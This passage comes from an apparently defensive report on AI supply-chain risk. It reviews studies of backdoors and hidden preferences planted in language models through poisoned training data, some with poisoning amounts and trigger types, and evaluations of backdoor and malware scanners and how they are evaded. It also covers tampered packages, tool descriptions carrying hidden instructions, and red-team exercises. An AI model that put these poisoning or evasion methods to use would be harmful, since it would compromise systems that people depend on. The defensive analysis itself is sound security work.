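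Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that reliably produced gibberish. The backdoor barely survived in the finished agent. When requests contained the rare string, the agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of them, and the rate for a single attempt was 0.07%. With 250 documents, all five runs ended at 0.0%, though 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens.

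The evidence is less complete for the file path, the more dangerous trigger. Experiments at 4 billion parameters tested it with 250 documents and with the full 100 million tokens, but with no amount in between. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 documents gave the command on 0.2% of requests after the first stage of post-training and on none by the end. So there is no evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand documents would produce a result close to 92.7%.

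The success rate also varies erratically with the amount of poison. One 1.7-billion-parameter model with about 10 million tokens of poison reached 20.8% with the rare string, while models of the same size averaged only 4.0% with ten times as much. The 20.8% comes from a single run on a smaller corpus, and results varied widely even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. With the file path and the full amount of poison, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84%. These results are too inconsistent to reliably estimate the smallest amount of poison that works.

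### Why post-training had opposite effects in two studies

In Hu's experiments, the largest model kept the strongest backdoor after clean post-training. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they tested how their planted comments would affect a model.

Researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked which of two otherwise identical answers the model gave a higher probability, so a score of about 50% meant no preference. With 0.1% poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, bringing the scores to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

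Graf and colleagues don't explain this trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training, but they didn't test the idea.

The most likely explanation is that one study used a trigger and the other did not. A general preference for Boeing affects how the model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on conversations changes those answers. If larger models learn the new way of answering more thoroughly, they would also lose more of the old preference. A backdoor with a trigger is more likely to survive because clean post-training data does not contain the trigger. A larger model's better memory for rare patterns then helps the attacker.

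Post-training also made Hu's backdoor visible. Straight after pretraining, a model doesn't know the format of an agent's requests and commands. With the file path, the 1.7-billion-parameter models succeeded on 2.9% of requests at that stage and on 55.9% after the first stage of post-training. The models had already learned the connection from the poison, but they needed the clean training to act on it. In Graf's study, the preference was measurable from the start, so fine-tuning could only weaken or preserve it.

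The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. With the percentage of poison fixed, Graf's larger models were trained on more poisoned text than the smaller ones but still showed less of its effect. The measurement method may explain some of the difference, since a small average shift in preference is easier to miss than one success in 32 attempts. Graf's test also used only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of rivals, so differences of a point or two among the fine-tuned models mean little.

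A fairly simple direct test would be to train the same models on the same preference, with and without a trigger, and put both versions through the same post-training. The explanation above fits the results but remains a guess until someone does this. A developer should not assume that post-training cleans a model, even if it has removed an unwanted opinion.

### Phantom Transfer and the limits of filtering

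The maintainers of the insurer's dataset could read every letter and still miss some kinds of poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning datasets that changed a model's preferences without mentioning what it was meant to prefer.

The researchers started with 52,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. A "teacher" model answered the prompts after receiving a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and a visible one to be brief. The researchers then used about 100 search patterns and a second model as a judge to find and delete every answer that referred to the target. The remaining answers looked short and sensible, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

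Models fine-tuned on these answers became more concise, as expected, but they also began to name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country. The effect passed between models from different companies, so answers written by Google's Gemma 3 could change OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It appeared in nearly all combinations of teacher, model and target in the main experiment, although its strength varied. In an additional test with Ronald Reagan as the target, one model named him in 96% of answers and another in only 6%, while models trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

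Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data before training, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, and it removed the answers it flagged as suspicious. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer in the dataset, but the preference remained in both cases. The researchers also made the preference appear only when the prompt contained a password, and the defences failed against that too.

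The mechanism is still unclear. The teacher's preference probably leaves traces in its choice of words across thousands of answers, too faint to find in any one of them. Prompts with many possible answers, such as requests for a story, transmitted the preference much better than prompts with only one or two correct answers. This fits that explanation, because the teacher has more choice of words in a story than in a temperature conversion.

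An important limitation of the attack is that, unless the researchers state otherwise, every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher. When they mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas in Souly's experiments it depended on the number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The trigger may again explain the difference, because this test used a general preference, which clean examples can dilute.

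A volunteer who adds a few hundred letters to a large dataset would therefore probably achieve little with this method, but somebody who publishes an entire dataset could achieve a lot. The failure of the filters is also less surprising when the whole dataset is poisoned, since they would have to remove everything. The insurer would do better to ask who made the dataset, and with which model, than to search it for bad examples.

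The harm in these tests was mild. Naming a favourite country is much less harmful than approving a false claim, and the main tests didn't measure whether the new preference affected the models' decisions. A dataset that made a claims model slightly favour one chain of garages could be profitable, but this is an extrapolation.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the poisoning taught it only to produce gibberish. The agent backdoor was tested in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the planted preferences in models of up to 1.3 billion. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

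Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes, which is weak evidence for extrapolating that far. Their post-training was also small by commercial standards, with about 150,000 examples in the first stage and only 200 tasks in the reinforcement learning. Many developers now add an intermediate stage that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody knows how it affects a backdoor. It could weaken the backdoor, or leave it intact for the same reason other clean training does.

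The payloads were also simple. Hu's agents repeated one fixed command, which a company could block or at least notice. They did not have to adapt an attack to a particular computer or hide a subtle flaw in their code. Whether a small amount of poisoned web text can teach behaviour like that is an open question at any scale.

The evidence on fine-tuning is closer to commercial practice. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and Draganov and colleagues changed the preferences of GPT-4.1. Both models are well behind the current frontier, but they were commercial products that had completed their developer's full training. An attacker can also tamper with a public fine-tuning dataset much more easily than with a web corpus. The insurer can do very little about the text its base model was trained on, but it chooses its own fine-tuning data, and every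 quarter it downloads a new edition of a dataset that strangers can add to.

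## What checks on incoming components can and cannot establish

The insurer can at least inspect each new edition of that dataset, as well as packages and models, before using them. Each check covers one of four questions: whether the file is the one the publisher released, who made it and from what, whether it runs harmful code, and whether the model behaves harmfully. People often assume that a good result on one question settles the others, for example that a signed model is safe.

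### Is this the file the publisher released?

A matching hash proves that the insurer's copy is identical to the file from which the recorded hash was computed. If the insurer copies the recorded hash from the download page, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. The insurer can avoid this problem by using a hash it recorded at its first download.

A signature is more useful for new versions, which the insurer has no earlier hash for. The checking software calculates the file's hash, confirms that the signature matches it, and confirms that the signing key belongs to the expected publisher. The last step is easy to neglect, but it matters because a lookalike account can produce valid signatures for its own files. The insurer therefore has to write down in advance whose signature it will accept for each component.

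A signature on a model's weights alone would leave the other files in the model folder, such as the chat template and scripts, unprotected. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that hashes every file in the folder and signs the full list of hashes. A change to the template therefore breaks the signature, just as a change to the weights does.

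Similarly, one version number in a package registry can cover several files, because maintainers often publish separate builds for different operating systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, maintainers could add another build to an old release at any time. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious build to a version that companies had used safely for years. A user who had pinned the version number but not the hash might then have installed it.

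PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced on 22 July that the registry had closed this gap by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used it. Developers had first discussed a limit in January 2024, but some projects relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python. The compromises of the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages revived the discussion in March 2026. In the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a supporter of the change pointed out that not all users pin hashes. PyPI then checked how the limit would affect the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a build for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

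The limit would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, since both used new version numbers. PyPI also warns users not to rely on it yet, because there is no standard way to confirm that a release is closed. A pinned hash gives better protection and works from the first day.

### Who made the component, and from what?

A provenance record describes how a file came to exist. For a package, it might name the source code, the build system and the publishing account. An attestation is a signed provenance record. PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024 under the PEP 740 standard. These attestations link a package file to the code repository and automated workflow that published it.

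If a project has published attestations with every release and a new version appears without one, that is a good reason not to install it. Users would see this if an attacker uploaded a file directly, as in the March attack on LiteLLM. The October attack is harder to catch this way because the attacker used the project's own pipeline, so an attestation would have named the right project. A more detailed record might have shown that the pipeline took its source code from a repository whose name differed by a single hyphen, but someone would still have had to notice the difference or write a rule to compare the names automatically.

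A provenance record for a model would name the base model, the datasets, the training code and the people responsible. The insurer has to take much of this on trust, because it can't check a model by repeating the training. An honest developer can also publish a complete record without knowing that one of the listed datasets is poisoned. The record is still useful because, as *Phantom Transfer* showed, people can't always judge a dataset by reading its examples. If a public warning later names a dataset or its author, the insurer can find out whether its model is affected.

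A bill of materials is an inventory of everything in a product. US government guidance from July 2021 set minimum contents for ordinary software: each component's supplier, name, version and other identifiers, its dependencies, and who compiled the entry and when. These contents work well for packages but leave out the training data and base model behind an AI model. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for these details in 2023 and 2024 respectively. A useful entry for the insurer's claims model would list the exact commit and hash of the base model, both adapters, the tokenizer, the chat template and the edition of the letters dataset.

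A bill of materials is mainly useful after somebody else has detected tampering, because it doesn't detect tampering itself. On 21 October, a company with an up-to-date bill of materials could have found within minutes every server that contained LiteLLM 1.107.0, including those where another package had brought it in, while a company without one had to search its machines individually. The bill of materials is reliable only if the build system updates it automatically, because people forget to update it by hand.

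### Does it run harmful code?

Most scanners for model files read a pickle file's instructions without running them, and check the functions those instructions call against a list. A blocklist contains functions known to be dangerous, so the scanner misses any that its developers didn't think of. An allowlist, which contains functions known to be safe, stops more attacks but also flags harmless models that use unusual code. Another kind of scanner loads the file in a test environment and records what it does.

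In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five open-source tools on 3,000 malicious models they had built to evade detection, and on 3,000 popular Hugging Face models that were probably harmless.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 0 | 2,834 |
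| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 961 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records its activity | 319 | 0 |

The tools missed the attack in 7,280 of 15,000 scans, or 48.5%, but results varied widely between them. Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so a security team would soon ignore its warnings. ModelTracer had the best balance, with no false alarms and a miss rate of 10.6% (the paper's text gives 8.4%, which doesn't match the 319 misses in its table). PyTorch's loader stopped all the attacks of two types but missed 96% of the third.

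Pradhan and colleagues designed these attacks to get past scanners, so the miss rates do not apply to ordinary malware. The results also depend on the attack. On 57 malicious models from an earlier study, PickleScan caught 7, ModelTracer caught 45 and PyTorch's loader caught all of them. The loader's false alarm rate varies too. It flagged 2% of the harmless models here, but in another group's test it rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face (15%).

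The researchers also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face. Four of the hub's five scanners flagged none of them, and the fifth marked two of the three attack types as suspicious. So a clean result on a model's page means only that these scanners found nothing they are designed to detect. All three attacks required the user to follow extra setup instructions from the publisher. A company that loads models into its own fixed software environment, and installs nothing a repository specifies, would be much less exposed.

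The insurer can limit the damage from malicious code that its checks miss by first loading an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine, with no credentials, no internet connection and no access to internal systems. If nothing suspicious happens, that is only moderate evidence of safety, because malicious code may recognise a test machine or wait for a later event. The insurer can then resave the weights in the safetensors format and use only the new file in production, which leaves behind any code in the pickle file.

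### Waiting for other people to find the malware

Delayed adoption means installing a new release only after it has been public for some time. GitHub chose a default wait of three days because it believes that most of these attacks are over by then and that a longer wait would hold back updates unnecessarily, as quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for less than two hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out.

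The benefit of waiting before adopting a new release depends partly on other people not waiting. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how, in the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, developers on GitHub began to report a "PyPI discrepancy" and question the package's integrity. Other projects that used the package reported the problem after detecting cryptocurrency mining in their own applications. Automated scans of new releases by security companies reduce this dependence on early users but don't remove it.

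Waiting also postpones security fixes, so most companies will want an exception for urgent ones. An attacker could exploit this by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix, so a person should confirm the problem from a second source, such as a public vulnerability notice, before skipping the wait.

The waiting period has to restart whenever a component changes. The Mir2k account added its trap to one model four days after uploading it, so a three-day wait counted from the upload would not have blocked the trapped version. PyPI has a similar gap because maintainers can add files to a release during its first 14 days. No reasonable wait protects against a backdoor in the weights, which could go unnoticed for years.

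### Does the model behave harmfully?

Ordinary accuracy tests rarely contain the trigger, but the insurer can search for it if it has some idea what it might be. For example, it could take 20 claims that the model should refuse and test each one with every garage name from its payment records, one name at a time. With 5,000 garages, this takes 100,000 runs of the model, which is affordable. If the backdoor worked 92% of the time, as in the invented example at the start, the attacker's garage would get about 18 approvals out of 20, while the others would average fewer than one. The test would miss any trigger that wasn't a garage name.

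*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on some of its roughly 800 backdoored models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. One method inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

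The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, so the result shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Even two-token triggers made from the same 24,000 tokens would give 576 million possibilities. Three methods that searched by gradually improving candidate triggers never found the real one. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model which is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion even if nobody finds a trigger.

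### What TrojAI learned about detection

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, worked on finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. Its final report appeared in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. In a large model, the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for a small addition to the input that changes the model's answers in the same way across many examples. It takes much more computing, but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. It is harder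 with language models than with image classifiers, because a language model can write almost anything, while an image classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers.

In a 2024 test on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The score, called ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. But the test used fixed trigger phrases and included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5.

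Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in a separate test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the median score by less than 0.05. The drop in the language-model test is still a concern because a criminal who can submit many claims may settle for a backdoor that works one time in three, and such a backdoor may also be harder to find.

The detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on. They were sensitive to changes in training settings, and the teams had to do a lot of new work to adapt a method from images to text. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the main test set, but less consistently on models the evaluators had held back. The programme did little work on language models above about 7 billion parameters, a range that includes many of the models companies now use.

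A trigger can be easy to detect inside a model if you already know what it is. TrojAI researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, on inputs with and without the trigger. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average at detecting whether the backdoor was active. The insurer couldn't train such a probe for an unfamiliar model because it would have no examples of the trigger.

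### Microsoft's search for leaked triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. When given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, these models frequently wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

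The scanner first collects 510 outputs in this way, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each token, and picks out fragments that recur in many of the outputs. It then adds each fragment to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

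The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed insult, and 5 of 6 that responded with insecure code. It didn't need to recover the exact trigger, since part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. It also found more backdoors than two earlier tools in every group of the researchers' own models that those tools finished scanning. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

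Memorisation may not be a dependable clue. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested for it on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence. They tested only one backdoor, but the result suggests that some backdoors leave little memorised material for the scanner to find.

The scanner's final step is also less general than the others. The researchers used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and anyone looking for a different kind of harm would need their own measure. In the insurer's case, for example, "Recommend payment" is a normal answer for a claims model, and the scanner's simple general questions would never lead to it. To have a realistic chance of finding the backdoor, the insurer would probably have to use its own claims as prompts and count unjustified approvals.

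Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best on fixed outputs, needs access to the weights and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. That seems right, given that TrojAI's detectors also did best on strong backdoors with fixed trigger phrases. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable. TrojAI measured how well detectors ranked models, while Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft counted how many models exceeded a set threshold, and had trained most of those models themselves.

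### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or situation, with no fixed wording to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to infer such triggers from the model's internal values. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues used a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal values on ordinary prompts, then looked for new prompts on which the two models still differed. Large differences tend to appear near the trigger because the clean model has not learned the hidden behaviour. In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and related prompts ranked near the top of 518 groups. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the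 triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That assumption is less plausible for a narrow trigger, such as one garage in one town, than for Harry Potter.

A company that can use a model only through an online service cannot examine its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports some success in detecting backdoors by repeatedly feeding a model its own output. The text gradually drifts towards patterns from the training data, which may include the trigger. This method exposed backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts.

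### Shortcuts that look like backdoors, and the problem of removal

A detector may also flag a shortcut that nobody planted. A clean model can learn shortcuts from its data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and TrojAI's researchers call these natural trojans. The model that approves anything on one broker's letterhead would have the same kind of flaw. Reese and colleagues report that natural trojans often caused false alarms. The programme found statistical methods that helped, but the report still lists a reliable way to tell natural trojans from planted ones as future research.

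For the insurer, this matters more when investigating the problem than when deciding whether to use the model. It shouldn't use a model that pays claims because of a letterhead, whatever the cause, but a detector's alarm alone doesn't justify accusing the model's publisher of an attack.

Repairing a backdoored model is an unsolved problem. Developers can retrain it on clean data, remove the parts that seem responsible, or train a new model to imitate its good behaviour. Some of these methods greatly reduced the attack success rate in TrojAI's tests while preserving most of the model's normal accuracy, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was gone. A defender can confirm that a known trigger no longer works, but the model may respond to another one. The insurer would usually do better to replace the model than to repair it. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 753 posts from developers' security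 discussions and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

### Three cases and four questions

The table applies the four questions to the October release of LiteLLM, to a lookalike repository such as the fake Privacy Filter, and to a hypothetical model that a reputable developer signed without knowing that someone had poisoned its training data.

| Question | Release made with stolen credentials | Lookalike repository | Faithfully signed model with a backdoor |
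|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Passes, because the project's own pipeline signed it | Passes if any valid signature is enough; fails if the insurer requires the genuine publisher's | Passes |
| Who made it, and from what? | The project is correct; a detailed record might show the wrong source repository | Reveals an unfamiliar account, although the attacker can invent the rest of the record | Passes, because the record is honest but the developer doesn't know about the poison |
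| Does it run harmful code? | Fails if a scanner recognises the code or a reviewer compares the package with the official source | Fails if a reviewer sees that the setup script fetches commands from the internet | Passes, because there is no harmful code |
| Does the model behave harmfully? | Not applicable, because the attack doesn't change the model | Comes too late if the malware runs during setup | Passes ordinary tests; a backdoor detector may find a strong backdoor with a fixed trigger |

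The first two attacks have fairly dependable countermeasures that take little effort. A pinned hash or a three-day wait would have kept out the October release, and a list of approved publisher accounts would exclude the lookalike even if every scanner missed its code. The insurer has no comparable protection against the third attack. It can run the garage test and a backdoor scanner, but it also has to limit what a wrong recommendation can cost, for example by having an adjuster approve every payment above a certain amount.

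## Why and when to include tampered components in a threat simulation

Checks on incoming components only help if staff use them, and some tampered components will pass every check. A threat simulation shows the insurer how it would cope if staff skipped the checks or a tampered component passed them. Some other activities with similar names or aims reveal very little about tampered components.

### Exercises, red-team tests and audits

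In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an unfolding incident without touching any systems. The insurer's security, data and claims staff might hear that the gateway release they installed this morning was malicious. They then have to decide who replaces which keys and whether to stop handling claims. The exercise quickly exposes unclear responsibilities, but it doesn't test what participants say about their systems. If somebody says every build uses pinned versions, the discussion continues on that assumption even if it is false.

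In a technical exercise, testers act on real or replica systems. The red team, which plays the attacker, might place a test component where the insurer's build server could pick it up. Testers alter this component to leave a harmless, traceable mark where a real attack would do damage. The insurer learns whether the component got in, what it could reach and whether anyone noticed.

Technical exercises are often secret. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union (2022) regulation on computer security in finance, requires some firms to undergo secret tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how to run them. The defenders, or blue team, don't know about the test, because people who expect an attack are likely to be more alert. Only a small control team inside the firm manages the test.

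In a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together. For example, the attackers change a chat template and the defenders check whether the change appears in their records. If it doesn't, they adjust the monitoring and try again. This works well for improving detection but shows little about how the defenders would perform without warning. The Commission's rules therefore schedule most joint work after the secret test. Both teams must replay the attack within 10 weeks of the end of active testing.

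A conventional penetration test is narrower than any of these because it often looks for technical weaknesses in a single system. A test of the insurer's gateway might find a badly configured login page, but it would not normally cover how the next version of the gateway is approved.

In AI, "red teaming" often means sending prompts to a finished model and looking for harmful answers. Testers could find a backdoor this way if they happened to try the trigger. But prompting doesn't test how the insurer admits new components or how its staff would handle an incident. Even if a model passes thousands of prompts, the server could later load an altered copy.

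An audit compares a company's records, settings and practices with a set of requirements. It can cover far more components than a red-team exercise, which usually follows only a few attack routes. A red team needs only one unpinned package for its attack, but an auditor who reads all the insurer's build files will find every unpinned package in them.

| Activity | What it can reveal about a tampered component | What it leaves untested |
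|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Unclear responsibilities, slow decisions, missing information | Whether the controls people describe really work |
| Technical exercise | Whether the component gets in, what it can reach, whether anyone notices | Routes the testers didn't try |
| Joint exercise | Which steps of the attack leave no usable record | How defenders react without warning |
| Red-team test by prompting | Harmful behaviour on the prompts that testers try | How components get in and how staff handle an incident |
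| Audit | Missing pins, old keys and unapproved publishers across many components | Whether people and systems stop an attack in progress |

### The case for inclusion

The argument for including a tampered component in a simulation is that companies can't fully vet what they take in, attackers do tamper with components, routine tests miss some of the tampering, and an exercise finds failures that a document review does not.

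Even a modest AI system can depend on more code than its owners could read, and nobody can reliably tell from a large model's weights whether it has a backdoor. The insurer can use fewer components and choose their publishers carefully, but it will still depend on some that it cannot fully check.

Criminals have repeatedly tampered with packages, model repositories and agent skills, so the evidence for these attacks is strong. The evidence for tampering with weights and training data comes almost entirely from research. This should affect which scenario the insurer runs first, but the simulation's premise holds as long as attackers use some of these routes.

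Routine tests miss some tampering. Accuracy tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, and a signature check would have accepted LiteLLM's malicious October release.

The premise about exercises has the least direct support. LiteLLM's history gives a plausible example. The team marked its exposed keys for revocation in May, so a reviewer who read only that record might have considered the matter closed, but a tester who tried the master key would have found that it still worked. This example relies on hindsight, and it doesn't show how often an exercise would catch something that a careful audit would miss.

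Together, the premises justify including a tampered component in a programme of exercises, but not prioritising it over every other threat. A company that can run only one exercise a year may reasonably choose ransomware. It could also combine the two by simulating an attacker who gets in through a malicious package and then deploys ransomware.

### Objections

Pinning an exact version would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, so some security teams will argue that ordinary software hygiene is enough. For a small company that uses a few packages and a hosted model from a large developer, pinning, delayed updates and limited access rights may well be a better use of money than an exercise. The argument is weaker for the insurer, because these measures would do little against a poisoned dataset. An exercise can also show whether analysts ignore a written pinning rule and install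 the newest gateway on laptops that hold production keys.

Backdoored weights are rare in practice, as far as anyone knows. That is a good reason not to start with weights, but it isn't an argument against simulating a malicious package or an altered chat template. Under the Commission's rules, a firm must select at least three scenarios, and at most one may involve a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" instead of current intelligence about attackers. This is a sensible proportion, and a claims model with a backdoor would qualify as that one scenario.

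Exercises are also expensive, and a full test under DORA is among the most expensive. Gathering intelligence about likely attackers typically takes about four weeks, and active testing must last at least 12. An external red team needs a manager and at least two other testers. Three people working full time for 12 weeks would spend 36 person-weeks on active testing alone. Testing live systems also carries risks, including crashes and lost data. But most companies don't need anything on this scale. A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and some preparation, and the insurer could try a single test component on a copy of its build server.

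Finally, testers who plant a component skip the hardest part of the attack, which is getting the victim to choose it. They do this because they have a deadline, while a real attacker can wait a year for somebody to mistype a package name. This may make the test seem unrealistic, but the Commission's rules deal with a similar problem by allowing a "leg-up", which is information or access that the control team gives to testers who can't progress on their own.

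A leg-up limits the conclusions that can be drawn from an exercise, but it doesn't invalidate what happens afterwards. If the control team installs the test component itself, the exercise can show whether the defenders notice it and remove it everywhere, but not whether the insurer's checks would have kept it out.

### When to fix basic controls first

The insurer should postpone a technical exercise if it can already predict the result. If its build file accepts the newest version of every package, testers will get a tampered component in, and the insurer will have paid them to confirm what it could have learned by reading the file.

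Before a technical exercise, the insurer needs a reasonably complete list of its components, with pinned versions for those in production. It also needs logs of downloads and outgoing connections to tell whether the defenders missed the test component or never had a chance to see it. Somebody must be able to replace the gateway's keys and restore an earlier model in case the exercise goes wrong. None of this has to be perfect, since the exercise is meant to find weaknesses.

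The European Union follows similar reasoning in DORA. The regulation reserves the most advanced tests for firms that its introduction describes as "mature enough from an ICT [information and communication technology] perspective" to reasonably carry them out.

A tabletop exercise can be useful much earlier because it costs little and can show which basics are missing. If nobody in the room can say which servers run the gateway, the insurer should identify them next. A small technical demonstration may also be worthwhile when managers refuse to pay for basic controls, although its purpose is then to persuade them rather than measure the defences.

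### Choosing a scenario

The insurer can start with its list of components and ask who could change each one, what the changed component could reach, and how soon anyone would notice. The answers for the invented claims assistant might look like this:

| Priority | Component and change | Who could change it | What it could reach | When the insurer would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway package that steals keys | Anyone who obtains a maintainer's publishing rights | Model and database keys, and every request | Within days, most likely from a public warning |
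| 2 | Public letters that favour one garage | Any volunteer whose letters the maintainers accept | Payment recommendations after the next training run | After months, perhaps during a review of paid claims |
| 3 | Remote weather tool whose description asks for bank details | The operator of the tool's server | Customer data that the agent can look up | After weeks or months, unless somebody checks what the agent sends |
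| 4 | Spanish adapter with a backdoor | Its author, before the insurer downloaded it | Recommendations on Spanish claims | After months, or never |
| 5 | Base model with a backdoor | The developer's staff, an intruder, or somebody who poisoned the training data | Every recommendation | After months, or never |

The order is a judgement, and multiplying scores for each answer would make it look more precise than it is. The gateway comes first because attackers have already used this route twice and the package can reach almost everything. The letters come next because strangers can contribute to them and the insurer downloads a new edition every quarter. A change in the weather tool could take effect at the next connection, but the insurer could limit the damage fairly easily by restricting what the tool receives.

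The adapter and the base model are lower on the list because the insurer chose them once and has pinned the files, so an attacker would need to have tampered with them before the insurer pinned them. If the insurer planned to replace the Spanish adapter next month with one from an unknown author, a tampered adapter would move up the list.

How long a change would go unnoticed also affects what the exercise can test. With the gateway, a public warning will probably arrive soon, so the exercise should concentrate on how fast staff find the affected servers and replace the keys. With the letters, there may be no warning, so the exercise should mainly test whether anyone at the insurer would spot the pattern in its own payments.

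A good set of scenarios should also cover different kinds of harm. Under the Commission's rules, the scenarios for a DORA test must include at least one that compromises confidentiality, one that compromises data integrity, and one that compromises service availability. The insurer could use the gateway for confidentiality and the letters for integrity. For availability, the scenario could be a malicious package that exhausts a server's memory, as one of the March LiteLLM releases did by accident.

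### How MITRE ATLAS describes the attack

Once the insurer has chosen a scenario, it needs to break the attack into steps that testers can carry out and defenders can look for. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue for this purpose called ATLAS. It lists attackers' goals at each stage, called tactics, and the techniques they use to reach them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. It has since grown and now has monthly releases.

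MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines the central technique in these attacks as gaining initial access to a system through hardware, data, AI software or a model. It adds that an attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack, for example to deliver a backdoor's trigger, so a scenario has to explain where that access comes from.

ATLAS has separate entries for the attacker's preparation. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* and *Publish Poisoned Models* describe attackers who release a new dataset or model, or an altered version of an existing open-source one. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers tools that attackers put in code repositories, package registries or tool registries, or run as remote servers. In these entries, "poisoned" covers more than training data with harmful examples, and a tool may count as poisoned because it contains a hidden instruction.

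A scenario can include a tampered agent tool in two ways. In MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, the tool is already malicious when the victim's agent gets it. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, the attacker alters a harmless tool that the agent already uses, perhaps by changing its description. The two cases test different controls. If the insurer's weather tool were malicious from the start, a careful review before installation might catch it. If the tool's operator changed the description six months later, the insurer would need to check the tool again after installation.

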